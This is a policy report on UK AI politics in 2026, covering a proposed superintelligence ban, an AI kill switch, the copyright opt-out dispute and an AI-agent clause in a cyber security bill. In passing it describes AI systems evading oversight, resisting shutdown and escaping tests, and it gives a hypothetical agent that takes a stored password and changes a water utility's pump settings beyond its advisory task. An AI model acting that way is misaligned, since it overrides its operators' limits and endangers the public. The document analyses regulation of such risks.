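A letter to Burnham on 11 September 2026 is a better guide to support for a ban. More than 70 MPs and peers asked him to back a bill prohibiting the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The signatories came from several parties but make up only about one in 20 members of the two Houses.

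Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had introduced the bill three days earlier under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. These bills almost never pass, and most MPs use them for publicity. The government did not support this one. Its next debate was due on Friday 13 November, and it does not seem to have got any further.

Peers can also raise the subject in short debates. In January the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax secured one on whether advanced AI would stay controllable (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He based his question on a warning by the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous AI that might evade human control. This was shrewd, because ministers can't easily dismiss their own security service as alarmist.

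### Has ControlAI changed government policy?

The campaign has not won its main demands, as the UK has no ban on superintelligence and no law on the most powerful models. But ministers do now have to say what they think about superintelligence. One minister, Narayan, claimed at Labour's autumn conference that Britain had effectively banned it already. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese reported.

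John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on other people's work without permission risks an expensive lawsuit from the owners, but that risk is not a ban. A company that owned or licensed its training data could go ahead. A shortage of data centres is also a poor safeguard, because the government is trying to build more.

ControlAI's influence is hard to separate from that of the news. Breese links the growing pressure on ministers to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said AI companies were failing to act responsibly, and to reports of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States. Those events would have alarmed MPs without any campaign, but ControlAI had been briefing MPs for nearly two years by then, so some already understood the subject and had proposals ready. Preparing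 them is probably ControlAI's most important achievement so far, though its effect can't be measured.

### What do other campaigners want?

Rights groups such as Liberty, Big Brother Watch and Foxglove focus on how AI already affects people, especially when the police or the welfare system uses it. They also lobby Parliament, but some of their clearest victories came from legal action. In August 2020 the Home Office scrapped an algorithm that helped sort visa applications, after Foxglove and the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants challenged it as discriminatory. The same month, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, in a case Liberty supported.

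ControlAI has not achieved anything comparable. Its task is also harder, because no British law forbids building a dangerous model. A group worried about discrimination can sue under the Equality Act, but one worried about extinction first has to persuade Parliament to pass a new law.

People without lawyers or contacts can use petitions. Cottle-Hunkin's petition, *Introduce urgent moratorium on AI Data Centres and BESS*, asked the government to stop approving data centres and large battery sites outside AI growth zones, partly to protect farmland. The government replies in writing to petitions that reach 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers them for debate at 100,000. The government replied to this one in September that it would not pause approvals, and by early December the petition had about 33,000 signatures.

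Other parliamentarians worry that Britain will regulate too much. In February 2024 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee argued that the government was too preoccupied with a narrow idea of AI safety and risked missing the benefits of AI. It considered warnings about human extinction exaggerated, a judgement that looks weaker now given what AISI has since seen AI agents do. The committee also warned that large companies might shape safety rules to keep out smaller rivals, and that concern still seems sound.

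Many members also think a shortage of AI is the more pressing problem. The Lords Science and Technology Committee's new inquiry is examining whether electricity prices and slow grid connections will leave Britain without enough data centres, according to Business Quarter's *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity* (2026). The inquiry began about two months after another group of parliamentarians asked for the power to switch data centres off.

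### What happened to the proposed AI "kill switch"?

The idea reached the Commons in June 2026, before peers took it up. Sobel, in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, proposed that a minister should be able to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, in an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

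- something had compromised an important computer network
- an AI system had caused this or contributed to it
- the result could be a catastrophe, such as large-scale loss of life or disruption to essential services

The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills, and failing to do so would be a crime. If officials stepped in to enforce those rules, the operator could go to the High Court, which could cancel the officials' requirements or award compensation.

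ControlAI backed the plan, and 11 other MPs signed it: seven Labour, two Conservative, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. MPs debated several new clauses to the bill on 16 June, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), but the bill went to the Lords without a shutdown power.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the idea there in September. He called it a "vital safety net" that could stop a runaway system before it damaged critical national infrastructure (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). Peers were examining the bill in Grand Committee, where they do not vote and one objection can stop an amendment. Members often propose changes at this stage mainly to make a minister respond.

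The Cabinet Office responded within days, saying on 11 September that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*. It argued that blocking a model in Britain would not prevent anyone from developing or misusing it elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is far more worried about AI than ministers are, made a similar criticism. He thought a British switch would do little to protect anyone from superintelligence built in America, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC's report.

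They are right about models that run abroad, which include most of the ones people worry about. But Sobel's proposal was about data centres in Britain. In Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, Miotti gave the example of criminals using a British data centre to launch cyber attacks. A minister could act in that case, and the Cabinet Office's argument isn't a reason to deny her the power to do so.

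Miotti also said the power would help if somebody were developing superintelligence in Britain, but Sobel's wording covers an AI system only once many people in Britain, or the providers of essential services, can use it, and only after something has compromised a network. A company could train a dangerous model in secret without meeting either condition. The wording might also not cover an agent that escaped from a test before its model's release, which is one of the more likely emergencies.

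Shutting down a data centre to stop a rogue agent could also do harm, because the same centre might hold a hospital's records. The proposal allowed for switching off a single system where possible and for practising shutdowns beforehand, which could both reduce that risk.

The government changed its position somewhat a month later, when Narayan announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. Ministers then proposed their own powers over AI companies. They had therefore accepted that the state needed to prepare for an AI emergency, but not that it needed an off switch.

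## How did technology firms and the creative industries fight over copyright?

In December 2024 the government proposed to let AI companies train models on copyright works without permission, unless the owners objected. The proposal set technology companies, which wanted freer use of books, music, pictures and journalism, against the people and businesses that own them. Fifteen months later the government dropped it as its preferred policy.

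### What counts as copying when a company trains a model?

Copyright lets the owner of a work decide who may copy it. It protects the way an author expresses something but not the facts or ideas, so anybody can learn Roman history from a book but can't reprint it. AI companies compare training to learning from the book, while rights holders point out that training starts with copying it.

Both descriptions are partly right, because training has several stages. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes them roughly as follows:

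- The developer collects billions of items, often with a web crawler, a program that visits websites and downloads their contents.
- It makes more copies while removing duplicates and converting the text or images into numbers.
- The model repeatedly makes predictions, such as the next word in a sentence, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to improve them.
- The finished model normally contains only the weights, although it can memorise a passage or picture that appeared often enough in the data.

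UK law clearly covers the copies made in the first two stages. Anyone who makes them in Britain needs permission unless a narrow exception applies. One exception allows temporary copies that are an essential part of a technical process, such as those in a web browser's memory. Another, introduced in 2014, allows data mining (using software to find patterns in large amounts of material) for non-commercial research. Neither would be much help to a company that downloaded novels in bulk to build a commercial chatbot.

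American law has a more flexible defence called fair use, which AI companies rely on. But judges have not settled its limits, and more than 70 copyright cases have reportedly begun in American courts.

Copyright law normally applies in the country where the copying happens. Large developers told the government that they train their main models abroad, usually in the United States. According to the UK Government's impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), officials knew of no frontier models trained in British data centres. A British start-up that adapts an existing model for, say, legal research is less able to move the work overseas. Strict copyright law may therefore be more of a problem for small British AI firms than for OpenAI or Google.

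### How would the opt-out have worked?

Ministers had tried to settle the question before. In 2022 the government proposed a copyright exception that would allow data mining for any purpose, then withdrew it after the creative industries objected. An attempt to agree an industry code of practice also failed, as Berry and Huang of the law firm Linklaters recount.

The December 2024 proposal was meant as a compromise and resembled an existing exception in EU law. An AI company could copy the drawings on an illustrator's website for training, for example, unless she had reserved her rights in a form that software could read, such as a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a website that crawlers should avoid. If she had, the company would need a licence from her. The exception would apply only to works the company had lawful access to, and the government planned to combine it with more openness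 about training data.

The illustrator's file would cover her own website, but not copies of her drawings that customers had posted elsewhere. Some crawlers ignore these files. Blocking other crawlers could remove her website from search results and reduce her sales. It was also unclear what would happen if she objected after a company had already trained on her work, or if she had a co-author who did not object.

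Rights holders wanted an objection to apply to a work wherever it appeared. OpenAI worried that this would force it to recheck its data before every training run, remove works and retrain.

The effect of the exception would have depended on how many copyright owners opted out. If most owners of valuable works had done so, developers would have needed nearly as many licences as before. If few had, perhaps because opting out was too difficult, the result would have been close to an exception with no opt-out. The government never worked out which was more likely.

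### What did the consultation find?

The consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 and received 11,520 responses. It offered four options.

| Option | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|
| Require a licence in all cases, with more transparency | 81% |
| Leave the law as it is | 10% |
| An exception with an opt-out, the government's preference | 3% |
| A broad exception with no opt-out | The lowest of the four |

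Older articles often give 88% for the licensing option, because the government's first count left out preferences sent by email.

These figures show how well the creative industries could mobilise people, and how few were willing to defend the government's compromise. They do not measure public opinion, because most responses came from the creative side and many repeated or adapted template letters, which officials counted separately.

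Technology companies were divided over the opt-out. Google supported a modified version. techUK told officials that some of its members saw the opt-out as the "minimum bar necessary" to stay competitive. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Startup Coalition preferred a broad exception. Several developers thought an easy opt-out would leave them with too little data to be worth having.

More than 90% of those who answered a question about transparency wanted developers to disclose the sources of their training material. Technology companies accepted disclosure in principle but wanted it to be high-level and voluntary. They argued that listing every work would be expensive, especially for small firms, and could reveal trade secrets. Many creators replied that a company ought to know already what it had trained on.

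### How good was each side's evidence?

Developers mainly argued that Britain was losing investment. OpenAI said that fair use had helped it invest in the United States, and that a clear copyright exception would give companies the certainty to spend billions in Britain. The Startup Coalition argued that companies would train on British works in other countries anyway, so Britain would miss the economic benefits.

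The Startup Coalition's argument is hard to rebut, but it also weakens the case for an exception. If a company can already train in the United States, a new British law may not persuade it to move its training to Britain. According to the impact assessment, the size of any gain would depend on other barriers. Energy prices and computing power also affect where companies train.

The largest number on the technology side comes from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which estimated what adopting AI could add to the British economy. The government converted that estimate into £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030. The estimate covers the use of AI throughout the economy, and British businesses can use models trained elsewhere, so it doesn't show what changing copyright law would add.

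Supporters of an exception also published three economic reports. Copyright Agency's *New UK report finds tech companies' economic modelling defective* (2026) describes a critique which found that the reports wrongly treated copyright as the main limit on AI growth, left out the effect on the creative industries and ignored the growing market for licences. The Copyright Agency represents rights holders, so it isn't neutral, but an estimate that counts one industry's gains but not another's losses can't settle the dispute.

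Rights holders argued that an exception would let technology firms take work they could otherwise sell and use it to build competing products. They also objected in principle. The trade body UK Music told the government that "consent must be obtained, never assumed".

The creative industries' favourite figure was the £146 billion they contribute to the economy, which Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, repeated in the UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026). About £62 billion of this comes from IT, software and computer services, a category that includes many AI companies. The remaining £84 billion is still far more than the £12 billion the government attributes to the AI sector. But this is the value of the whole sector, and nobody expected a copyright exception to eliminate all of it.

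Some of the survey evidence was weak too. The impact assessment cites a report by the Independent Society of Musicians in which 99% of creators surveyed said AI companies had taken their work without consent. In another survey, by an organisation that collects payments for artists, only 22% had identified their work in AI training and 63% were unsure. The 22% figure seems a more believable measure of what creators know, because developers rarely publish their training data.

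Licensing deals strengthened rights holders' case by making it harder to claim that developers cannot get permission. The Independent Publishers' Guild said that 39% of its members had already licensed content to AI companies or were in talks to do so. But most reported deals are between large companies, and the Creators' Rights Alliance warned that individuals could expect very small payments. Stronger copyright might therefore help a record label much more than an independent illustrator.

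### How did artists and peers fight the data bill?

On the last day of the consultation, more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, released an album of recordings of empty studios. Its track titles formed a sentence telling the government not to legalise music theft. National and regional newspapers carried the same campaign message on their front pages that day. In April, authors protested outside Meta's London office over its use of pirated books.

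Campaigners needed a bill they could amend, and the Data (Use and Access) Bill was already going through Parliament. It was mostly about other uses of data and did not contain the opt-out, but Baroness Kidron, a film director and independent member of the Lords, used it to propose new duties for AI companies. Her first amendments would have required companies with links to the UK to follow British copyright law wherever they trained their models, identify their crawlers and disclose what they had copied.

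The Lords passed those amendments in January 2025, and the government used its majority in the Commons to remove them. In May, more than 400 artists and creative businesses, including Elton John, Paul McCartney and Dua Lipa, signed a letter asking Keir Starmer to support a later version that focused on transparency. The Lords then voted against the government four more times.

| Lords vote in 2025 | For the copyright amendment | Against |
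|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 145 | 126 |
| 12 May | 272 | 125 |
| 19 May | 289 | 118 |
| 2 June | 242 | 116 |
| 4 June | 221 | 116 |

MPs repeatedly rejected the amendments, including by 297 votes to 168 on 14 May. That day the government relied on the Commons' control of public spending, arguing that new transparency rules would cost money to enforce. Peers reworded the amendment and sent it back to the Commons, in the back-and-forth between the Houses known as ping-pong.

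The Lords gave way in June, as the unelected House usually does. The Act received Royal Assent on 19 June without a duty on AI companies to disclose their training data. Instead, it required ministers to publish a report on copyright and AI and an economic assessment of all four options within nine months, with a progress statement before then. Fairhurst (2026), in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, described the report as part of a parliamentary compromise.

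A duty to publish a report was much less than Kidron had asked for, but it meant that ministers had to compare the opt-out publicly with the alternatives. They also had to explain how they expected the opt-out to affect both creators and AI companies.

### What did the High Court decide in Getty Images v Stability AI?

While officials were writing the report, the High Court ruled on the first British case about copyright and AI training. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. The case did not settle whether it is legal to train AI on copyright works without a licence, although many people had hoped it would.

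Getty dropped that claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, as Press Gazette (2025) reported. In a later High Court ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith wanted the court's order to record that Getty had abandoned the claim, so that no one would later suggest the court had decided it.

Getty still argued that Stability had broken British law by bringing the finished model into the country. Importing an "infringing copy" of a work is illegal if the importer knows, or has reason to believe, that it is one. An item made abroad can count as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright.

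The judge accepted several parts of this argument in her judgment of 4 November 2025. She found that a model could be an "article" even though it is not a physical object, and that making its weights available for download in Britain, and people there downloading them, counted as importing it. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, she also found that Stability would have had the necessary knowledge, partly because its staff had discussed how often Getty's watermarks appeared.

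Getty's claim against Stability failed because the judge found that Stable Diffusion's finished weights had never stored copies of Getty's photographs. Getty argued that copying during the model's development was enough. The judge called this "entirely misconceived", in a passage quoted in Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025).

Getty won a small part of its case on trade marks because some generated images included its watermarks. The judge described those findings as "extremely limited".

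She allowed Getty to appeal on the importing claim because reasonable lawyers could disagree about what "infringing copy" means for an AI model. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The court does not appear to have given judgment by early December.

A win for Getty could make it illegal to distribute some foreign-trained models in Britain without licences for the works used to train them. It would matter most for models that people can download, because a company that keeps its model on American servers and lets British customers use it through a website could argue that it has not imported the model.

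The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes from the High Court's decision that companies can avoid British copyright law by training their models abroad. That is broadly true if a model holds no copies of the works it was trained on, but it may not be if the model has memorised them. A court in Munich treated song lyrics in OpenAI's output as evidence that its model had memorised them. A British claimant with similar evidence might succeed where Getty failed, whatever the Court of Appeal decides.

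### What did ministers decide in 2026?

The government published both documents on 18 March 2026. It no longer preferred the opt-out, citing strong opposition, gaps in the evidence, and rapid changes in AI and in other countries' laws. The impact assessment did not put a monetary value on the costs or benefits of any option, or identify a preferred option.

Ministers also did not adopt the option that 81% of respondents preferred. They worried mainly that developers would delay new models or withdraw from Britain if models trained abroad had to meet British licensing rules. They proposed to work with industry to develop best practice on transparency, which might inform a later law. They also left open a narrower exception, for example for scientific research or online safety, which would not allow anyone to copy songs to build a music generator.

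So neither industry got the law it wanted. The documents do not change the law and leave the legality of training unsettled, as DLA Piper noted. In practice, a company that copies works in Britain to train a commercial model still needs a licence. A company that trains abroad faces less legal risk in British courts, at least until the Court of Appeal rules.

Progress since March has been slow. A petition by Edward Phelan, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a legal duty to disclose the copyright works used in AI training. The government replied in August that it would look at best practice on transparency as part of a review of how creators control their work.

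The end of DSIT has also made it harder to see who is in charge. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, asked the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, which minister now leads on AI and copyright. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), also asked about several promised pieces of work:

- a consultation on digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's voice or appearance), originally due in summer 2026
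- a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, with an interim report due in autumn
- the review of creators' control over their work

She requested a reply by 30 October. The government does not appear to have published one.

### Why did the campaign move ministers?

The government's own report lists the strong views in the consultation among its reasons for dropping the opt-out. This is good evidence that the campaign mattered, and clearer evidence of influence than most campaigners or think tanks can offer. The report doesn't show how much the celebrities added to the influence of the thousands of less famous people who responded. In ALCS's *Dame Caroline Dinenage MP* (2026), Dinenage says she was struck by the depth and breadth of creators' concerns, and not only by stars such as Elton John and Paul McCartney.

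The creative industries were large and unusually united. Authors argue with publishers about royalties, and musicians argue with record labels, but all of them wanted AI companies to ask permission. The technology companies could not agree on what to ask for. Only 3% of respondents supported the compromise, and some of the largest AI developers opposed it, so ministers had few people to help them defend it.

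Newspapers helped the campaign, and they also had a financial interest in it because they own valuable archives and want AI companies to pay for them. That interest doesn't make their reporting wrong, but it gave creators' arguments a prominence that an AI start-up's case for easier access to data was never likely to get.

Kidron knew the film business and had spent years amending technology laws in the Lords. The government had no majority there, so opposition parties and independent peers could delay a bill that ministers wanted passed. They could not force the Commons to accept the amendment, but every vote brought more publicity and made a concession more attractive.

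Ministers also made the campaign easier by announcing a preferred option before they had good evidence for it. They could not say how many people would opt out, how much AI training would move to Britain, or what creators would lose. Better evidence might have strengthened the case for the opt-out or led ministers to drop it sooner. Without it, they were asking a successful industry to accept a definite loss of control for an uncertain gain, much of which would go to other companies.

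Perhaps the creative industries' greatest advantage was that existing law already favoured them. They only had to persuade ministers to leave the law alone to stop the opt-out, but a duty of transparency required the government to pass new legislation, and five victories in the Lords were not enough to secure it.

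## How did powers over AI agents get into the cyber security bill?

In the summer of 2026 Baroness Kidron, who had led the Lords' fight over copyright, and other peers tried to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill to restrict dangerous AI systems. The government's bill was meant to protect services such as hospitals, electricity and drinking water from cyber attacks and computer failures. The government rejected the peers' AI amendments around the start of September. On 19 October it proposed its own AI clause, and the Lords agreed to it a week later.

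### Whom does the bill regulate?

The bill updates the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the NIS Regulations). They apply to operators of essential services in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and to some digital service providers, according to a minister in a Lords debate reproduced by Westminster Brief. These organisations must manage the risks to their computer systems and report serious incidents. Each sector has its own regulator. In England, for example, the Drinking Water Inspectorate checks water companies on behalf of the environment secretary, and the rules cover companies that supply at least 200,000 people.

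The bill would extend the rules to several more kinds of business:

- data centres above a certain size
- managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT systems
- critical suppliers, which regulators could designate one by one

The version of the bill that the government introduced in November 2025 lets a regulator designate a supplier only if the supplier directly supplies an organisation the rules already cover, relies on computer systems to do so, and could cause serious disruption if those systems failed. The most serious breaches could bring a fine of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

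Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that the bill leaves out most of the public sector. The law firm Travers Smith, in its briefing *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, also finds the bill narrower than the equivalent EU law and less prescriptive about what companies must do.

An incident under these rules can be an accident as well as an attack. If an AI agent shut down a pumping station by mistake, the water company would have to respond much as it would to a hack or a faulty software update. But the company that developed the agent's underlying model might have no duties, and nothing in the original bill was designed to find out why an agent had misbehaved.

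### What did peers want to add?

Kidron's shortest AI amendment would add "an AI product or service" to the bill's definition of a digital service. She wanted ministers to say whether the definition covered large language models and chatbots, according to her note in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which lists the changes peers had proposed by 21 August.

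Her most ambitious amendment would have set "red lines" for any AI product that counted as a digital service. The developer would have to show that the product could not, among other things:

- evade human oversight or resist being shut down
- copy or improve itself, or acquire computing power, in ways that put data at risk
- carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure by itself, or greatly speed them up
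- help terrorists or hostile states to attack infrastructure with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons

AISI would have had to assess and approve each product before anyone could offer it in Britain. That would have turned AISI from an adviser into a licensing authority.

Kidron's amendment would also have set a very hard test. Its wording concerned what a product is capable of, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since completed AISI's hardest simulated break-in on every attempt. OpenAI could have argued that the public version has safeguards, but AISI's testers have got round such safeguards before. Read strictly, the amendment might have kept the best models out of Britain, including those that companies use to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

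Another amendment, from Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, contained the shutdown power that Alex Sobel had proposed in the Commons. Data centre operators and AI providers that failed to prepare for a shutdown could face up to two years in prison. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before resuming operations.

Some peers wanted to narrow the bill, which defines an incident as an event "capable of having" a harmful effect on computer systems. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, proposed "likely to have" instead. The change would have spared companies some paperwork but made the bill less useful for dealing with AI agents. An agent that gets hold of a password it should not have and does nothing with it is capable of causing harm, even if harm was never likely.

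### How did the government's position change?

The change took about seven weeks:

- **Around the start of September:** the minister answering for the government in the Lords rejects the peers' AI amendments.
- **7 September:** Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, tells the Commons that AI agents are increasingly able to act on their own.
- **11 September:** the Cabinet Office publicly rejects the shutdown power.
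- **12 October:** Narayan says the government is considering how the bill could protect essential services from AI.
- **19 October:** the government tables its own amendment.
- **26 October:** the Lords agree to it.

The announcements of 12 October went well beyond the bill. Narayan reported that two pilot projects using frontier AI had found and dealt with 1,352 weaknesses in the government's own software, across 18 departments, and he extended the programme. He also promised to explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help others verify claims about AI systems, such as a company's account of how it trained a model.

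The government also began planning for serious incidents involving AI agents. Officials would need to work out quickly what had gone wrong, contain it and help the people affected. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), such an incident could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments normally prepare for. An agent can work overnight and try the same method on hundreds of organisations, so waiting until the next morning to plan a response may be too slow.

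Narayan called this work "first steps", and the government does not appear to have published a plan by early December. The planning is separate from the bill. Ministers can write a plan and train a team without new legislation, but they need legal powers to make a company hand over its records or let investigators in.

Narayan promised only to consider changes to the bill itself, for example to identify and report near misses, reduce AI-driven risks across organisations, and make sure that people understand AI incidents and share the lessons. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, asked whether the pledges went far enough. The question was reasonable on 13 October, because ministers had announced plenty of work on AI agents but no new legal duty. They tabled the amendment six days later.

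### What does the clause allow ministers to do?

The clause mostly gives ministers the power to set detailed duties later, in secondary legislation, after consulting the industry. It is meant to help the government understand how cyber security incidents involving AI happen and stop them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

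Smith, who criticised the clause on the news and opinion website UnHerd, wrote that the powers behind those duties would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and make developers test their own models. It could penalise companies that refused. This would be a big change for AISI, which can currently only ask companies to cooperate. Kidron wanted to go further, with a rule that no model could go on sale until it had passed its tests, but the government has not accepted this.

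How much the clause matters will depend on several definitions that ministers still have to settle, including what counts as an AI agent. Utilities have used automatic controls for decades, so if the rule covered every automatic valve, regulators would receive too many reports to handle. Limiting it to the newest frontier models would miss an older model that somebody had connected to the wrong system.

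Defining a near miss will be at least as hard. Agents often try something that fails or that they lack permission to do, then try something else. Most of this is harmless, and some of it is how they solve problems. Companies would need to know which attempts to report, such as when an agent tries to get round a security control after being told to stop. If the definition is vague, cautious companies will report everything and others will report nothing.

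The amendment came with a limit on sharing information abroad. Telecompaper reported that the government would restrict sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Incident reports can describe weaknesses a company has not yet fixed, so there is good reason to be careful about who sees them.

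No company has any new duty under the clause yet. Parliament still has to pass the bill, and ministers then have to consult, draft the regulations and get Parliament to approve them.

### What would happen if an agent went wrong at a water company?

Suppose a large English water company uses an AI agent to reduce its electricity bill. The agent's job is to recommend when to run the pumps. One night it finds a stored password, logs in to the control system and starts changing the pump settings itself. An engineer notices after 40 minutes and cuts off the agent's access. Pressure drops in a few streets, but the water stays safe.

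If the bill became law in its present form and ministers had not yet written the AI regulations, the water company would have to decide whether this was a reportable incident. It probably would be, because the agent interfered with a system that the water supply depends on. According to Business Quarter, the bill covers significant incidents that affect the security of a system even if they do not immediately disrupt the service. The company would have to send the regulator and the NCSC a short notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, and a fuller report within 72 hours.

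If the engineer had caught the agent as it tried the password, the answer would be much less clear. The company could reasonably decide that nothing significant had happened, and no other water company would learn that the same agent might do the same to it. Reporting near misses is supposed to fill this gap, and think tanks had been proposing something similar for AI since 2024.

| Question | Under the bill's ordinary rules | What AI regulations could add |
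|---|---|---|
| Who must report? | The water company | The firm that supplied the agent, or the developer of its model |
| What must they report? | A significant incident | Near misses as well |
| What evidence must they keep? | Enough to answer the regulator's questions | The agent's instructions, permissions and record of actions |
| Who may investigate? | The Drinking Water Inspectorate | Investigators with powers to inspect the AI company and test its model |

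The right-hand column shows what regulations could do under the powers that ministers and Smith have described. Ministers have not yet decided on any of it.

Evidence of why the agent acted as it did would be easy to lose. An investigator would want the agent's exact instructions, the model version, its permissions and a record of each step it took. An engineer whose first concern is the water supply might delete the agent and restore the old settings, accidentally destroying much of this evidence. Some of the records might also be on the developer's servers in America, where the company may keep them for only a few weeks. A duty to preserve the records would therefore be one of the more useful requirements the regulations could include, and it should cost very little.

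The water company might not have built or run the agent itself. If a managed service provider ran it, that provider would probably have its own duties to report to the Information Commission. It would also have to identify customers the incident had probably harmed and keep them informed, but the customer here would be the water company. The bill does not require the water company to notify its own customers in the same way, so the families with low water pressure might hear nothing about the agent.

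The Drinking Water Inspectorate is expert in water but presumably knows much less about why language models ignore instructions. AISI has that expertise but no power to investigate, and the NCSC can help the company recover but does not regulate it. A good investigation would need all three to work together. It would help if the regulations said who was in charge, since the company might otherwise have to answer the same questions from each of them.

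### Does the clause reach AI companies anywhere in the world?

Smith wrote that the clause would give the government power over AI companies "located anywhere in the world". The government's factsheet describes the measures as narrow and not a general framework for AI. Both descriptions can be true, because Smith's is mainly about where the companies are and the factsheet's is about what the rules are for.

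Smith has a point about location, but the clause is less unusual than her article suggests. The law firm Travers Smith explains that the bill already covers newly regulated businesses that provide relevant services in the UK, even if they are not established there. A foreign company that runs the IT for a British hospital could disrupt it as badly as a company in Leeds could, so it would be odd to exempt the foreign company. The same is true of a foreign AI developer.

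The factsheet is right about the bill's purpose. The bill protects computer systems that essential services rely on, so it would not naturally cover a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, a hiring tool that discriminates or an image generator that makes fake nudes of real people. Regulations made for essential services probably could not deal with most of the harms that worry the Ada Lovelace Institute or the Joint Committee on Human Rights.

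Despite its narrow purpose, the clause could affect more than a few AI companies, because energy companies, hospitals and data centres use the same general-purpose models as everyone else. According to Smith, if one of them used a model, both the model and its developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier. If ministers took that view, the clause would apply to every frontier AI company that sells to British businesses, since each probably has at least one customer that runs an essential service.

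The bill's original test for a critical supplier makes this less likely than Smith implies. To qualify, a supplier has to deal directly with the regulated organisation, and its failure has to threaten serious disruption. Anthropic would not qualify because a water company used Claude to write press releases, since losing Claude would not disrupt the water supply. If the company bought an agent to run its pumps from a software firm that had built it on Claude, the direct supplier would be the software firm. Smith also mentions open-weight models, which anybody can download. If a British utility downloaded one without telling its Chinese developer, it would be hard to call that developer the utility's direct supplier.

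An effective rule on AI agents might have to go further than that test. In the pump example, the software firm might have no idea why the model ignored its instructions, and only Anthropic could find out. Investigators may not get an answer if the regulations cover only the direct supplier. But extending them to the developer would make them start to look like the law on frontier models that ministers say they are not writing. The government could limit this by requiring developers to help only after a serious incident, without giving them general duties in advance.

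Smith also exaggerates when she writes that the British state would be able to regulate AI for the first time since it became widely available. The Information Commission and Ofcom have investigated Grok, and Parliament has made some AI tools illegal. The new power would let the state examine a model because of how it behaves as an agent, without first having to show that the model misused personal data or spread illegal content.

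It may be difficult to enforce any of this abroad. Ofcom has struggled to collect fines from small foreign websites. The leading AI companies are much more likely to comply, because they have large offices in London and want to sell to the British government. Open-weight model developers with no staff or customers in Britain have less to lose by ignoring a letter from the government.

### Did Parliament have enough time to examine it?

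Smith's complaint about scrutiny is stronger. The government introduced the clause at the last stage when the Lords normally make substantial changes to a bill, and peers had seven days to read it before the debate.

By then the bill had been in Parliament for 11 months. A Commons committee had examined it in February and received about 40 written submissions, from organisations including Microsoft, Cloudflare, National Grid and the campaign group PauseAI UK, according to Parliament's record of the bill. The Lords committee that checks whether bills give ministers too much power had reported on 21 July. The AI clause did not exist yet, so neither the committees nor the organisations could comment on it. The Lords committee's advice is most useful on clauses like this one, which gives ministers a good deal of discretion.

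Smith expected the Lords debate on 26 October to be the only real chance to examine the clause in either House. The Lords finished their third reading on 2 November, and MPs got another chance when the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. MPs can reject or change amendments at this stage, but they usually have a few hours for all of them. The government also had a majority in the Commons, so it was very unlikely to lose a clause it had written.

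In October peers defeated the government twice on other parts of the bill, Martin reported. They voted for regular reviews of how well the new law was working, and for a register of countries that threaten Britain's cyber security. Agents are changing so fast that a definition written into the AI clause in 2027 may be out of date by 2028, and regular reviews would give Parliament a chance to notice.

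On 16 November a Lords committee on national resilience made the opposite criticism of the bill to Smith's. It found the bill's scope limited and wanted ministers to extend cyber regulation to more organisations. It also asked them to make sure regulators had the resources to enforce the rules. An AI clause makes those resources more important, because regulators will need staff who understand agents as well as staff who understand networks.

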